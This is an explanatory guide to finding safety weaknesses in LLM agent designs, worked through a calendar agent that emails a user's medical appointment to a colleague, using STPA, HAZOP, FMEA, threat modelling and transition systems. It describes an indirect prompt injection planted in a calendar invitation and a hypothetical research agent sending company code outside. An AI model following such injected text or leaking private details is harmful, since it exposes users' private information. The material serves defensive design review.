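# Finding safety weaknesses in autonomous agent designs: scenario review, threat modelling and formal verification

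## The agent under review and how to describe it

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through tools or actuators, and uses the result to choose the next. People who build or approve such systems want to know how an agent could cause harm before it reaches real users. Three families of methods serve that purpose. Structured scenario, gap and mitigation review (scenario review) comes from accident prevention in fields such as aviation. Threat modelling comes from computer security, and formal verification from mathematical logic and computer science. All three work on a description of the agent rather than on the agent itself, so their results depend on how accurate and complete the description is.

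Autonomy has no agreed definition. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) describe autonomous systems as those that make their own decisions in pursuit of a goal, with little human intervention, in complex and unpredictable surroundings. An assembly-line robot doesn't meet the last condition, however clever it is, because the factory controls everything it encounters. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed products, uses a more practical definition that requires an agent to have write access to a computer and be able to choose its tools.

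In most of these newer agents, a large language model (a program that learned from text to produce text) picks the action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the ordinary software around the model the harness, and defines it as the software that runs the control loop, executes tools and manages turns. On each turn, the harness gives the language model all the text so far, known as the context. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as a request to send an email. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the context and starts the next turn. In Dehghantanha's account of attacks on agents (*SoK*, 2026), the loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

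### A calendar agent with three tools

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an agent small enough to analyse by hand. Its job is to resolve scheduling conflicts after each edit to a user's calendar. It has three tools:

- `list_events` returns every event with its details.
- `update_event` changes the details of an event.
- `send_email` sends a message to an address.

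A user adds an "STD treatment appointment" for noon tomorrow, which clashes with a one-hour work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then notifies the colleagues concerned in an email that discloses the medical appointment.

No attacker was involved, and every tool worked correctly. The user approved a step, but was asked only about the time of the meeting. Doshi and colleagues constructed the case to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often real agents leak. They also chose a narrow agent because they think it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. Any method will therefore look somewhat easier to apply to this example than it would to an assistant with two hundred tools.

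### Weaknesses of design, code and training

Security engineers have long distinguished bugs from flaws. In *Avoiding the Top 10 Software Security Design Flaws*, Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014) use "bug" for a problem in the implementation and "flaw" for a mistake or oversight in the design, even when the flaw appears in code. Language-model agents have a third source of problems, training, which can produce a model that misjudges a situation.

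A weakness belongs to the design if it would remain after the programmers had implemented the design without error and someone had swapped in a better language model. If the calendar agent had emailed the wrong Bob because the harness misread an address, that would be a bug. If the language model fails to recognise that "STD treatment" is sensitive, that is a weakness of training, and a better language model would make the mistake less often. The design weakness is that any event detail can go into any email with no safeguard except the language model's judgement, and this would still be true with a better language model.

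Bugs still matter, because an analysis of the design is of little use for an agent whose code departs from it. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined ten widely used open-source agents and isolated the harness code whose behaviour depends on the language model's output. On average, the developers' own tests executed 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in that code, and caught about a third of the faults the researchers planted there. Line coverage ranged from 5% in one agent to 93% in another. Using their own test generator, the researchers then found 122 bugs in these agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

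### Why testing leaves most sequences untried

Running the finished agent and watching it, the obvious alternative to analysing the design, can't cover every possible run because there are too many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calendar holds 20 events, each event can move to any of 10 slots, and an email goes to one of 10 addresses and discusses one of the 20 events. The agent then has 1 + 200 + 200 = 401 possible calls at every step, which gives 401⁵, or about 10 trillion, different runs of five calls. At one test per second, testing them all would take around 330,000 years, and the count ignores differences in wording.

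Testers don't need all of these runs, since most are absurd or equivalent to one another, but they do need a rule for choosing among them, and there is no accepted rule for agents. Developers of conventional software can at least measure which lines and branches their tests reached. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that such measures miss what characterises an agent, such as the path it takes through its tools or the state of its memory. Practitioners fall back on edge cases, samples of past runs and acceptable failure rates, which they choose for each project.

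An agent may also behave differently when a test is repeated. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on 15 models the same tasks five times each, with sampling randomness set to zero where possible. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but vary their order, and they often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. The researchers score this consistency per task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs, so an agent that succeeds four times in five gets only 0.36. They used two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The order of actions often determines whether a run is safe. For example, an email sent before any private detail enters the agent's context cannot disclose one.

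Attackers make this worse because they look for sequences that the testers skipped. But testing is still the only check that runs the real language model with its real tools, and none of the methods below replaces it.

### Three questions about one design

In a scenario review, the analyst starts from an outcome that people want to avoid and works back to the ways the design could produce it. For each way, the analyst identifies the gap between the safeguard the scenario requires and what the design provides, then proposes a mitigation, which is a change that removes the scenario or makes it rarer or less harmful. The version with the most detailed instructions is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out for engineers of all kinds. STPA treats safety as a matter of control rather than of broken parts, which suits the calendar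 agent because its parts work but their combination does harm.

In threat modelling, the analyst asks who could make the agent go wrong. A threat is a way in which an adversary could cause a loss, although Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes that some security people use the word for the adversary. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines the activity more broadly, as analysing representations of a system to identify concerns about security and privacy. By that definition, Bob's email falls within threat modelling even if no attacker is involved. The narrower sense is more useful here because it keeps the method distinct from scenario review, and because looking for a clever opponent turns up different problems from looking for an accident.

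Formal verification checks whether the described system can ever reach a forbidden state. The analyst writes a formal model, a mathematical description of the design that is distinct from the language model inside the agent. The analyst also writes a property, a precise statement that every run of the formal model should satisfy. Software then searches for a counterexample, a run that breaks the property, or establishes that none exists, sometimes only up to a fixed number of steps. Leahy and colleagues explain that many systems are too complex to verify directly, so engineers verify a simplified model that should preserve the characteristics that matter.

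### Losses and hazards

All three questions need an account of what counts as going wrong. A loss is an outcome that the people affected want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas recommend that each group with a stake in the system name what it values, and that the analyst then turn each value into its loss. Doshi and colleagues do this for the calendar agent, where the user values privacy and the other attendees value timely news. Adding the other dangers they mention, and one more, gives this list:

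- L1: Private information reaches someone whom the person concerned did not choose to tell.
- L2: An attendee hears of a change too late, or never.
- L3: An important meeting moves or disappears against the user's wishes.
- L4: Scheduling conflicts stay unresolved.

L4 is included because an agent that never emails anyone and never touches the calendar would be perfectly safe with respect to L1 and L3, but useless. The handbook also requires that losses not name a component or a cause, and none of these entries does. "The language model hallucinates" is left out because it is one of many possible causes of a loss.

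A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions outside the system are unfavourable. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, where the release of radioactive material is the hazard and the resulting deaths are the loss. The plant's engineers can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind or the location of the nearest city. For the calendar agent, one hazard behind L1 is that an outgoing email contains details of an event its recipient does not attend. Whether this causes harm depends on Bob, who may never open the message. A hazard behind L2 is that the calendar shows a different time from the attendees' latest notice.

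### Who commands whom: the control structure

The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against searching for a perfect representation, because different representations expose different problems. STPA uses a control structure, which shows who can command whom and what information comes back. The calendar agent's control structure has only a few lines.

| Who commands | Command | Who or what receives it | What comes back |
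|---|---|---|---|
| User | calendar edits, answers to questions | agent | questions, proposed changes |
| Agent | `update_event` | calendar | event details, through `list_events` |
| Agent | `send_email` | attendees, by way of the mail service | nothing |

Leveson and Thomas remark that just drawing a control structure can make hidden flaws obvious, and the "nothing" in the last row is an example. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the agent might negotiate a new time over email, but none of its tools can read email. If Bob replies that 3 pm is impossible, the agent finds out only if the user passes the message on or Bob's answer appears in the calendar.

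The middle row has a less obvious gap. In STPA, every controller has a process model, its working picture of whatever it controls. To write a discreet email, the agent needs a model of which details are private and from whom, but nothing in the description of `list_events` suggests that the tool supplies one. According to Doshi and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, offers only minimal, optional annotations. The calendar tool therefore need not label private details, and the agent has to guess from an event's title which details are private.

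According to the handbook, a control structure does not show physical connections, is not an executable model, and does not assume obedience. The arrow from user to agent means that the user can send instructions, but the agent may not follow them. For the calendar agent, the worst omission is message content, because the `send_email` arrow is the same whether the message says "moved to 3 pm" or names a clinic.

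### What flows where: the data-flow diagram

Threat modellers usually draw the data instead. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends a data-flow diagram as the minimum and describes it as a simplified view, with just enough detail to understand the security properties of the system. In the calendar agent the flow that matters runs in a line:

calendar → context → language model → email text → mail service → Bob

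The medical appointment and Bob's meeting enter the same context, and the language model writes the email to Bob from that context. The leak is unsurprising when the agent is drawn this way. Doshi and colleagues name this shared context as a main difficulty in controlling what an agent discloses, since any tool's output can influence everything the model writes afterwards.

On top of the flows the analyst draws trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a line in the design across which data or commands pass between parties that are trusted to different degrees. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* gives the border between the public internet and a private network as an example, and advises that data crossing such a line may need validation, or may have no business crossing at all. The calendar agent has at least three:

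- Calendar entries cross one when they enter the context, because other people write some of them.
- The language model's output crosses one when it becomes a tool call. Dehghantanha recommends treating the language model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking before anything executes it.
- Email crosses one on its way to recipients who are entitled to see some of the user's calendar and not the rest.

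The leak passes through the last two with no check at either. The entry of calendar text into the context allows a more serious problem, prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. If the calendar accepts invitations from strangers, a stranger can write in the description field that the assistant should email the week's events to a certain address. Dehghantanha calls this the indirect form; in the direct form, the attacker addresses the agent as a user would. Arce and colleagues' 2014 rule to strictly separate data from control instructions, and never to process instructions from untrusted sources, would forbid this arrangement. A language model receives both data and instructions as one stream of text, so the rest of the design has to make up for the missing separation.

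A data-flow diagram doesn't show when or how often something happens. It looks the same whether the agent emails every attendee once after a change, emails nobody, or emails Bob forty times, so it gives almost no information about L2. It also doesn't show authority, since an arrow from user to agent could represent an order or a remark. Shostack + Associates add that people sometimes mistake the diagram for the whole threat model.

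### Which steps are possible: the transition system

Formal verification needs a description precise enough for software to search. A transition system consists of a set of states, a starting state, and the steps that lead from one state to another. Here is a tiny one for the calendar agent, as an illustration, with Bob as the only other attendee. Its state is a triple $(r, p, d)$ of yes-or-no facts, with 1 for yes:

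- $r$: private details are in the context.
- $p$: Bob is still waiting to hear about a change.
- $d$: Bob has received private details.

The agent starts at $(0,0,0)$ and can take these steps:

| Step | Permitted when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | always | $r$ becomes 1 |
| `update_event` | always | $p$ becomes 1 |
| `send_email`, meeting details only | always | $p$ becomes 0 |
| `send_email`, private details included | $r = 1$ | $p$ becomes 0, $d$ becomes 1 |

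The property is that $d$ stays 0. The run in the story breaks it in three steps:

$$(0,0,0) \to (1,0,0) \to (1,1,0) \to (1,0,1)$$

In a shorter counterexample, the agent lists the events and immediately sends Bob a private detail, without having moved any meeting. The disclosure therefore doesn't depend on the conflict in the story, and a safeguard that applied only to emails about rescheduled meetings would miss part of the problem. The agent can reach six of the eight states, all except the two with $d = 1$ and $r = 0$.

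The table deliberately leaves out how the language model decides, so any permitted step may come next. Dehghantanha argues that operators must assume the language model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. A design that keeps $d$ at 0 under that assumption does so whatever the language model produces. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, ask the same kind of question about a single plan, namely whether a finite sequence of actions $\pi = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ satisfies a safety property $\varphi$. The transition system lets a reviewer ask it about all plans at once.

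The triple's drawback is that it leaves out so much. It reduces an email's whole text to one fact, whether it includes private details, and somebody has to decide beforehand what "private" means. An entry that reads "coffee with Dana" is harmless to most colleagues but very revealing to one of them. The triple also omits likelihood, so a leak that happens daily looks identical to one that happens once a century. Dantas and colleagues list inaccurate formal models among the weak points of the whole approach, because the software will check a wrong model just as thoroughly as a right one.

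### Assumptions, and the cost of a missing piece

An assumption is something the analysis takes to be true without checking it. Analysts make dozens, mostly without noticing, and the useful habit is to write down those that would overturn the result if they were false. For the calendar agent:

- A1: Every event has the right attendees and a correct privacy label.
- A2: The user reads each confirmation before answering it.
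- A3: No route to email exists other than `send_email`, and nothing else carries event details to colleagues.
- A4: If the design includes a guard (software outside the language model that allows, blocks or escalates an action), every tool call passes through it.
- A5: Each tool does what its description claims and nothing more.
- A6: The harness code implements the design.

Some of these already look weak. On A2, Doshi and colleagues point out that people who receive too many prompts stop paying attention to them. They consider A5 reasonable for tools a company builds itself but doubtful for tools from an open market. Xiong and colleagues measured low test coverage, which is a reason not to take A6 for granted.

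A3 is probably false as the agent stands. `update_event` changes the details of an event, which the people attending can normally see. An agent that writes "moved because of a clinic visit" into the description of Bob's meeting has told Bob without calling `send_email`. Many calendar services also notify attendees automatically whenever an event changes. Neither the control structure above nor the data-flow diagram shows a path from the calendar to Bob, and in the transition system `update_event` never changes $d$. Working from these descriptions, a scenario reviewer would find no command to examine on that path, a threat modeller would find no boundary to inspect, and a verification tool could correctly prove, for the modelled system, that a well-guarded `send_email` keeps the information from Bob. The three results would not be independent evidence of safety, because they would all rely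 on the same incomplete description of the agent.

The formal model has another gap of this kind. In the example conversation, the opening message announces the new event by its title. If that notice enters the context, $r$ can become 1 without any call to `list_events`. Doshi and colleagues mention, as one conservative option, a rule that forbids `send_email` after `list_events`. That rule makes the leak impossible in the transition system above, but the leak remains possible when the notice is in the context.

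A team can also get the scope wrong when it sets the purpose of the analysis, not just when it makes the drawings. If it agrees to consider only attackers, it will never discuss the leak to Bob, and it may approve a design that does nothing if it leaves L4 off its list.

The methods can repair some of this themselves. Leveson and Thomas allow an analyst to start with an incomplete control structure, reasoning that the analysis will show where feedback or control is missing, which is how the absent reply path was found. But that gap was right next to a component already drawn. Things that nobody thought to draw are harder to find, and Leahy and colleagues call it inherently impossible to model unknown aspects of the environment.

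Many omissions are easier to find, because the missing piece is recorded in the deployed configuration. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines an agent's action space as everything it can reach: its tools, its permissions, and the systems it can talk to. An analyst can get that list from whoever administers the accounts and compare it with the drawings line by line. If the calendar credential also permits sharing the whole calendar, sharing belongs in all three drawings, even though the agent has no tool by that name. Automatic notices to attendees belong there too, because the handbook draws the system boundary around the parts the designers have some control over, and they can switch these notices off.

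## Reviewing scenarios, gaps and mitigations

Scenario review is a family of procedures, and no single standard defines it. Engineers in chemicals, aviation, car making and software use different versions, with different worksheets and vocabulary. What the versions share is a record, which the analyst fills in once for each way the design could lead to a loss. It has six entries:

- Scenario: how the loss comes about, in enough detail that a colleague could act it out.
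- Safeguard required: what the design would need in order to prevent it.
- Safeguard present: what the design has now.
- Gap: the difference between the two.
- Mitigation: the change that closes the gap or narrows it.
- Person responsible: who makes the change.

Writing down the required safeguard before looking at the existing one helps analysts find gaps. An analyst who starts from what the design already does can easily mistake that for the requirement and miss gaps.

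The procedures differ mostly in how the analyst finds the scenarios, which is the hard part.

### Hazards and constraints

STPA, the most detailed of these procedures, begins with losses, and the calendar agent has four: disclosure (L1), late news (L2), unwanted changes (L3) and unresolved conflicts (L4). The analyst then writes the hazards. Leveson and Thomas give each hazard a fixed form, which names the system, the condition to prevent and the losses it can lead to. For the calendar agent, with the system left implicit:

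- H1: Private details sit where someone not entitled to them can read them [L1].
- H2: The calendar shows a different time from the attendees' latest notice [L2].
- H3: The calendar contains a change that the user does not want [L3].
- H4: Two events that the user means to attend still overlap shortly before they begin [L4].

H1 covers more than email, because `update_event` can put the same details into a description that Bob can read.

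A hazard must be a state that the system never needs to be in. Leveson and Thomas reject "aircraft in flight" for this reason, even though every crash from the air starts in that state. "Private details are in the context" is not a hazard either, because the agent has to read the calendar to resolve a scheduling conflict. Leveson and Thomas also ban the word "unsafe" from hazard descriptions, because the hazard should define what unsafe means. They suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards.

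Inverting a hazard gives a system-level constraint, such as "private details must not sit where someone not entitled to them can read them". A second kind of constraint limits the damage once the hazard has occurred. For H1, it might be that the user must find out about a disclosure soon enough to act. The calendar agent fails to meet this constraint because nothing in its design shows the user the emails it sent. Neither constraint specifies a filter or any other device. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a solution this early can hide better ones, such as never letting the agent write free text.

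### What the agent has to know

The next step is the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom. Leveson and Thomas add each controller's responsibilities to it. For each responsibility, the analyst works out what the controller must know to fulfil it, then looks for the feedback that supplies this knowledge.

| Agent's responsibility | What it must know | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|
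| Move an event once the user agrees | Which proposal the user accepted | The user's answer |
| Tell attendees about each change | Who attends, and what each has heard | `list_events` for who attends, nothing for the rest |
| Keep private details from attendees | Which details are private, and from whom | Nothing |

The two missing sources are the gaps that the control structure had already exposed.

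### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that creates a hazard in a particular context. The analyst takes each command in the control structure and considers four ways it could go wrong: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. The calendar agent gives two commands that change anything, `update_event` and `send_email`, so the table has eight cells. A call to either tool is over as soon as the agent makes it, so the fourth way doesn't apply and six cells remain.

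| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `update_event` | U1: Agent does not move a meeting when it overlaps another event and the user has agreed to a new time [H4] | U2: Agent moves an event when the user has not agreed to the change [H3] | U3: Agent moves a meeting less than 30 minutes before its old start [H2, H4] | Not applicable |
| `send_email` | U4: Agent does not email an attendee when the time of the event has changed [H2] | U5: Agent emails an attendee when the text contains private details of another event [H1] | U6: Agent emails the new time before the calendar has accepted the change [H2] | Not applicable |

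The 30 minutes is a placeholder that somebody has to replace with a considered number.

Every entry includes a context, usually after the word "when", because a command that was unsafe in every context would not be in the design. The context has to be the actual situation. "Agent emails Bob when it wrongly believes the appointment is public" is a poor entry because the belief is one possible cause of the disclosure, and the analyst hasn't started looking for causes yet. "Agent emails Bob, which embarrasses the user" is worse because it gives an outcome but no context, so the analyst can't turn it into a requirement.

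Leveson and Thomas advise keeping entries like U4, which some analysts would strike out because many calendar services notify attendees automatically. STPA is a worst-case method, and the automatic notice may be switched off or fail.

Leveson and Thomas also claim that the four categories are provably complete. This claim covers the columns but not the contexts, so a cell can hold several unsafe actions and the analyst can still miss one. For commands with parameters, they recommend asking whether the value could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. An email that says "the meeting has moved" without giving a time contains too little. The email to Bob contains too much, because sending it was right but it should have left out the sentence about the clinic. An agent that moves the meeting by half an hour when the clash lasts an hour has also chosen too small a value, and U1 to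 U3 don't include this case.

People are controllers too, and STPA treats them the same way. The user's confirmation is a further command, from the user to the agent:

- U7: User does not answer the agent's question when an overlap is about to begin [H4].
- U8: User confirms a new time when the email that follows will contain private details [H1].
- U9: User confirms the 3 pm slot after another event has taken it [H4].

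U8 is what happened in the story.

A single click has no duration, so the fourth cell is empty here as well. But many products offer an "always allow" button, which grants permission until somebody withdraws it. The fourth cell then needs an entry: the user leaves the permission in place after private appointments have begun to appear in the calendar [H1]. This is why Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to recheck every cell marked "not applicable".

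### Why an unsafe action would happen

The analyst now looks for causes. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a set of workshop slides from MIT and Google, sorts them by where the control loop goes wrong. Its example is an engineer who does not roll back an online service to its previous version when the current one is harming customers.

- The controller is at fault if the engineer sees correct error reports and still does nothing, perhaps because the organisation prizes speed of development.
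- The feedback is at fault if the monitoring sends artificial requests that never touch the broken part.
- The control path is at fault if the engineer gives the command but a freeze on changes blocks it.
- The controlled process is at fault if the command arrives and the service refuses it, for instance to protect an emergency repair that someone made by hand.

The same four places yield different stories for the calendar agent.

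| Where the loop goes wrong | An attendee hears nothing (U4) | Private details go out (U5) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The agent knows that Bob attends, but exhausts its budget of steps after `update_event` | The calendar marks the appointment as private, and the language model gives it as the reason anyway, as polite emails often do |
| Feedback | Dana joined through a forwarded invitation, and the attendee list omits her | The calendar has no privacy labels, and the title is an abbreviation that the language model misreads |
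| Control path | The agent calls `send_email`, but the mail service rejects the message and returns no error | The agent writes only the new time, but the mail service attaches an earlier thread that contains the reason |
| Controlled process | The message arrives, and Bob's mail program files it as spam | Bob is entitled to the details, but his mailbox forwards everything to an assistant who isn't |

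In the two lower rows, the agent gives a reasonable command but the hazard still occurs. An analyst who only explains the entries in the table of unsafe control actions will miss these scenarios, so Leveson and Thomas treat them as a separate type. To include security, they also ask how an adversary could cause each scenario. An extension called STPA-Sec develops this further.

### Two cells carried through to a mitigation

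Inverting each unsafe control action gives a constraint on a controller. For example, U5 becomes "the agent must not email an attendee text that contains private details of another event". These constraints go in the "safeguard required" entry in the record.

Doshi and colleagues derived two requirements for the same agent by going straight from losses to harmful behaviours, without a table of commands. One restricts notification emails to essential details (time, location, title and description) unless the user explicitly authorises more. The other has the agent promptly notify all other attendees whenever it updates an event. These requirements are only an example, but both concern email, so neither covers U1, U2 or U3 in the table or restricts what the agent may write into an event. "Promptly" can't be tested without a time limit. The essential details also include the title, which is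 where the private information appears in "STD treatment appointment".

Here are full records for U4 and U5, with an invented time limit.

| Entry | Missing notice (U4) | Disclosure (U5) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent moves Bob's meeting to 3 pm and calls `send_email`. The mail service rejects the message without an error. The agent ends the task, and Bob turns up at noon. | The agent lists the events, moves Bob's meeting, and names the clinic appointment in its email to him as the reason. The user approved 3 pm but never saw the text. |
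| Safeguard required | The user learns within ten minutes which attendees have not been sent the new time | No details of one event go to someone who attends only another, unless the user has approved the exact text |
| Safeguard present | None, as `send_email` returns nothing | The language model's judgement, and a confirmation that covers only the time |
| Gap | Nobody can distinguish a sent notice from a lost one | Nothing checks the text between the language model and the mail service |
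| Mitigation | The mail tool returns "accepted" or "rejected". The harness keeps a list of attendees still to notify and shows it to the user after ten minutes. | The harness fills in a fixed template with the title of the recipient's own event, the old time and the new time. Any other text needs the user's approval. |
| Person responsible | Developer of the mail tool | Developer of the harness |

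The mitigation for U4 fixes a flaw that Leveson and Thomas single out as common, in which a controller assumes its last command worked and gets no feedback if it didn't. The mitigation doesn't help if Bob's mail program files the notice as spam, because the mail service has still accepted the message.

The template blocks the disclosure whether the language model ignored a privacy label or never had one. It does not cover an attached thread or a reason that the agent writes into the event description, so each of those needs its own record. The template also stops the agent from writing "would 4 pm suit you better?" without asking the user, so some conflicts will take longer to resolve, which is L4. The record should include this drawback so that whoever approves the mitigation can see it.

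### Guide words and failure modes

Two older procedures find scenarios differently. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, a team goes through a drawing of the plant one section at a time. For each section, the team states the design intent, such as "coolant flows at 20 litres a minute", and applies a list of guide words to it. Here "no" means that no coolant flows, "more" that too much flows, and "reverse" that it flows backwards. For each deviation that makes sense, the team records its causes, consequences, existing safeguards and actions.

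HAZOP transfers easily to a data-flow diagram, where each arrow plays the part of a pipe. Take the arrow from the language model to Bob, with the intent "Bob receives the new time of his meeting":

- No: Bob receives nothing.
- More: Bob receives the same notice forty times.
- As well as: Bob receives the new time and the reason for the change.
- Part of: Bob learns that the meeting has moved, but not to when.
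- Other than: a different Bob receives the notice.
- Late: Bob receives the notice after noon.

The team can find the disclosure in a few minutes with the guide word "as well as", but this depends on how it worded the intent. If the team had written "Bob receives an explanation of the change", an email about the clinic would have fulfilled the intent, and no guide word would have revealed the disclosure. Leveson and Thomas make this objection to methods that search for deviations, since these methods assume that the specified behaviour is safe.

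Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. The analyst records how each part can fail, what would cause the failure, and what effect it would have. For the calendar agent, `list_events` might return yesterday's data, or the harness might cut off a long address. FMEA covers such faults thoroughly but is much weaker at finding problems like the email to Bob, in which every tool worked. An analyst can list "discloses private details" as a failure mode of the language model, but must first identify it by some other method.

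Many versions of FMEA rank the failures with a risk priority number, the product of three scores from 1 to 10. Severity ($S$) is how bad the effect would be, occurrence ($O$) is how often the failure happens, and detection ($D$) is how hard it is to notice in time. Two invented failures show the problem:

| Failure | $S$ | $O$ | $D$ | $S \times O \times D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail tool sends a private message to the whole company when the address field is empty | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
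| `update_event` puts a meeting in the wrong slot after a time-zone error | 5 | 6 | 3 | 90 |

The score gives a company-wide disclosure the same rank as a nuisance that users mostly notice. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, 21 give a score of 90, with severities from 1 to 10. The ratings are only ranks, and nobody has established that a 10 is twice as bad as a 5, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. Multiplying also has odd effects on priorities. Improving detection of the mail failure from 5 to 4 lowers the score to 72, while reducing its severity from 9 to 8 lowers it only to 80. A simple fix is to sort by severity first and review everything above a chosen severity, whatever its score.

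Occurrence is the hardest score to defend for an agent. Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities make sense only for random failures, and that software and people don't fail randomly. Language models are a partial exception because a tester can run the same request a thousand times and count the errors. But the count applies only to the requests tested, and users will send others. STPA avoids this problem by leaving out likelihood, as the transition system does. Its rankings are based on losses, since every entry traces back to at least one.

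FMEA suits parts whose failures people already understand, such as a mail server or a robot's sensors and motors. HAZOP suits a team that has a settled design, drawn as flows, and enough experience to recognise a plausible deviation. STPA is the better choice when software and people share control, and it can begin when the design is only a sketch. For the calendar agent, a sensible combination is STPA for the whole system and FMEA for the mail and calendar services. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, state that it has found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison, but controlled experiments are a better guide than the developers' own assessment.

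### What reviews of AI systems have produced

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the use of STPA on frontier AI (the most capable general systems) as recent. The early examples are mostly demonstrations on paper. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company and might send the company's code outside. The analysis lists six losses and assumes an earlier threat model supplied 18 hazards, four of which the paper shows. It then gives 15 unsafe control actions for four of the commands and traces four of those actions to their causes.

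Those causes are only partly technical. In one scenario, a software bug stops a command from taking effect, and nothing in the design checks the result. In another, staff see a problem but delay the shutdown because the company wants the work finished, and the people responsible for security lack the authority to insist. A list of components would cover the bug but not the commercial pressure.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) is more general. STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA. The paper describes a single control loop, with people in charge of a system that contains an AI, and gives 16 generic loss scenarios for analysts to use as prompts. Eleven arise on the human side, of which five concern how the people decide and six concern what they believe about the AI. For example, people may come to depend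 on the system too much to switch it off, relax a rule because nothing has gone wrong yet, or overestimate or underestimate what the AI can do. Four scenarios concern the AI system itself, and one concerns the channel that carries commands and information.

A user who sees fifty faultless notices and then clicks "always allow" is relaxing a rule in this way. The user controls the calendar agent, which in turn controls the calendar. The prompts are less useful for the agent's own tool calls, because Barrett and colleagues excluded systems in which an AI is the controller. They also excluded groups of agents, outside attackers and every phase except operation.

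In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) took twelve well-known causes of human error and looked for an equivalent of each in agents built on generative AI. Fatigue becomes a context too large for the agent to process, and distraction becomes material in the context that draws the agent away from its rules. The short position paper has no experiment or worked STPA table, so it mainly provides questions for reviewers to consider. These are most useful for scenarios in which the agent has the right information but still acts wrongly. For instance, reviewers can use the fatigue entry to ask what the calendar agent does with 2,000 events.

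None of this shows that STPA finds more in AI systems than another careful method would. Mylius compared the results with a published safety argument for the same setup, but that argument was never meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Barrett and colleagues made no comparison and call their list a starting point. They tried it on one invented system and themselves judged it easy to apply.

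The analysis by Mylius also shows how easily unsafe control actions can be confused with their causes. It traces four unsafe control actions, but one is a properly given command that had no effect, and another is a wrong answer returned to the controller. Strictly, both belong to the search for causes. This probably makes little difference, because an analyst who completes every step should reach the same scenarios either way.

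The figures for conventional software are more striking but no better controlled. Thomas and colleagues report that 26 hours of engineers' time was enough to find seven critical flaws in a design that Google had already approved for release. Mylius cites an earlier Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects behind at least four major incidents. Both accounts come from people who promote the method, and neither includes a comparison with the same hours of ordinary design review.

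### How a review goes wrong

The usual weakness is a scenario like "the agent leaks data", which is too vague to be wrong or to design against. Leveson and Thomas consider the most common mistake to be listing single factors, such as "no privacy label" or "mail service down", without a story that connects them. Each factor can look tolerable alone. A missing label does little harm if the user reads every email, and unread emails do little harm if the labels are right, but data is disclosed when both weaknesses occur together. A scenario is unfinished if a colleague who was not in the room can't read it and identify which step the mitigation interrupts.

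Reviews also have no clear stopping point. Barrett and colleagues know of no technique, including STPA, that guarantees a complete list of hazards. The number of prompts also grows quickly as tools are added. The calendar agent's nine cells, each with four places to look for causes, produce 36 prompts. An assistant with 200 one-shot tools would have 600 cells and 2,400 prompts, even with only one context per cell. Leveson and Thomas keep large analyses manageable by starting with broad commands and adding detail later, so a team might at first treat every tool that sends something outside the company as one command. Some teams now have a language model draft the entries, as in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), where the software creates one slot for each controller, command and type of error, and an engineer makes the judgements.

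The team should agree on a stopping rule before it starts, or the review will end when the meeting runs out of time. One workable rule is to stop when every cell contains an entry or a written reason for being empty, and the last round of scenarios has produced no new constraint. This doesn't prove that nothing is missing, but it lets an outsider see where the team stopped. A reviewer who doubts the result can start with the cells marked "not applicable".

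Some mitigations consist only of an instruction to train the model, such as "Train the model not to disclose private details." This may well make disclosure rarer, but it leaves the gap in the U5 record open. Bellay and colleagues compare this with the older approach to human error, which blamed the individual and prescribed education or discipline. They don't oppose training, but they note that safety engineers also change the system around the person because they assume some errors will happen anyway. They argue that agents need the same treatment.

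"Monitor the agent's emails" is an incomplete mitigation until someone specifies who reads them, how soon, and what that person can do about a bad one. A monitor is another controller, so it belongs in the control structure with its own commands and feedback, and its failure to act needs a cell in the analysis table. In the delayed shutdown that Mylius analyses, the monitoring worked but the response didn't. For the email to Bob, a monitor that reads messages after they are sent can't prevent L1. It would have to hold each message until a person or system had checked it, and the record should then state how long the message may wait, because a longer delay makes L2 more likely.

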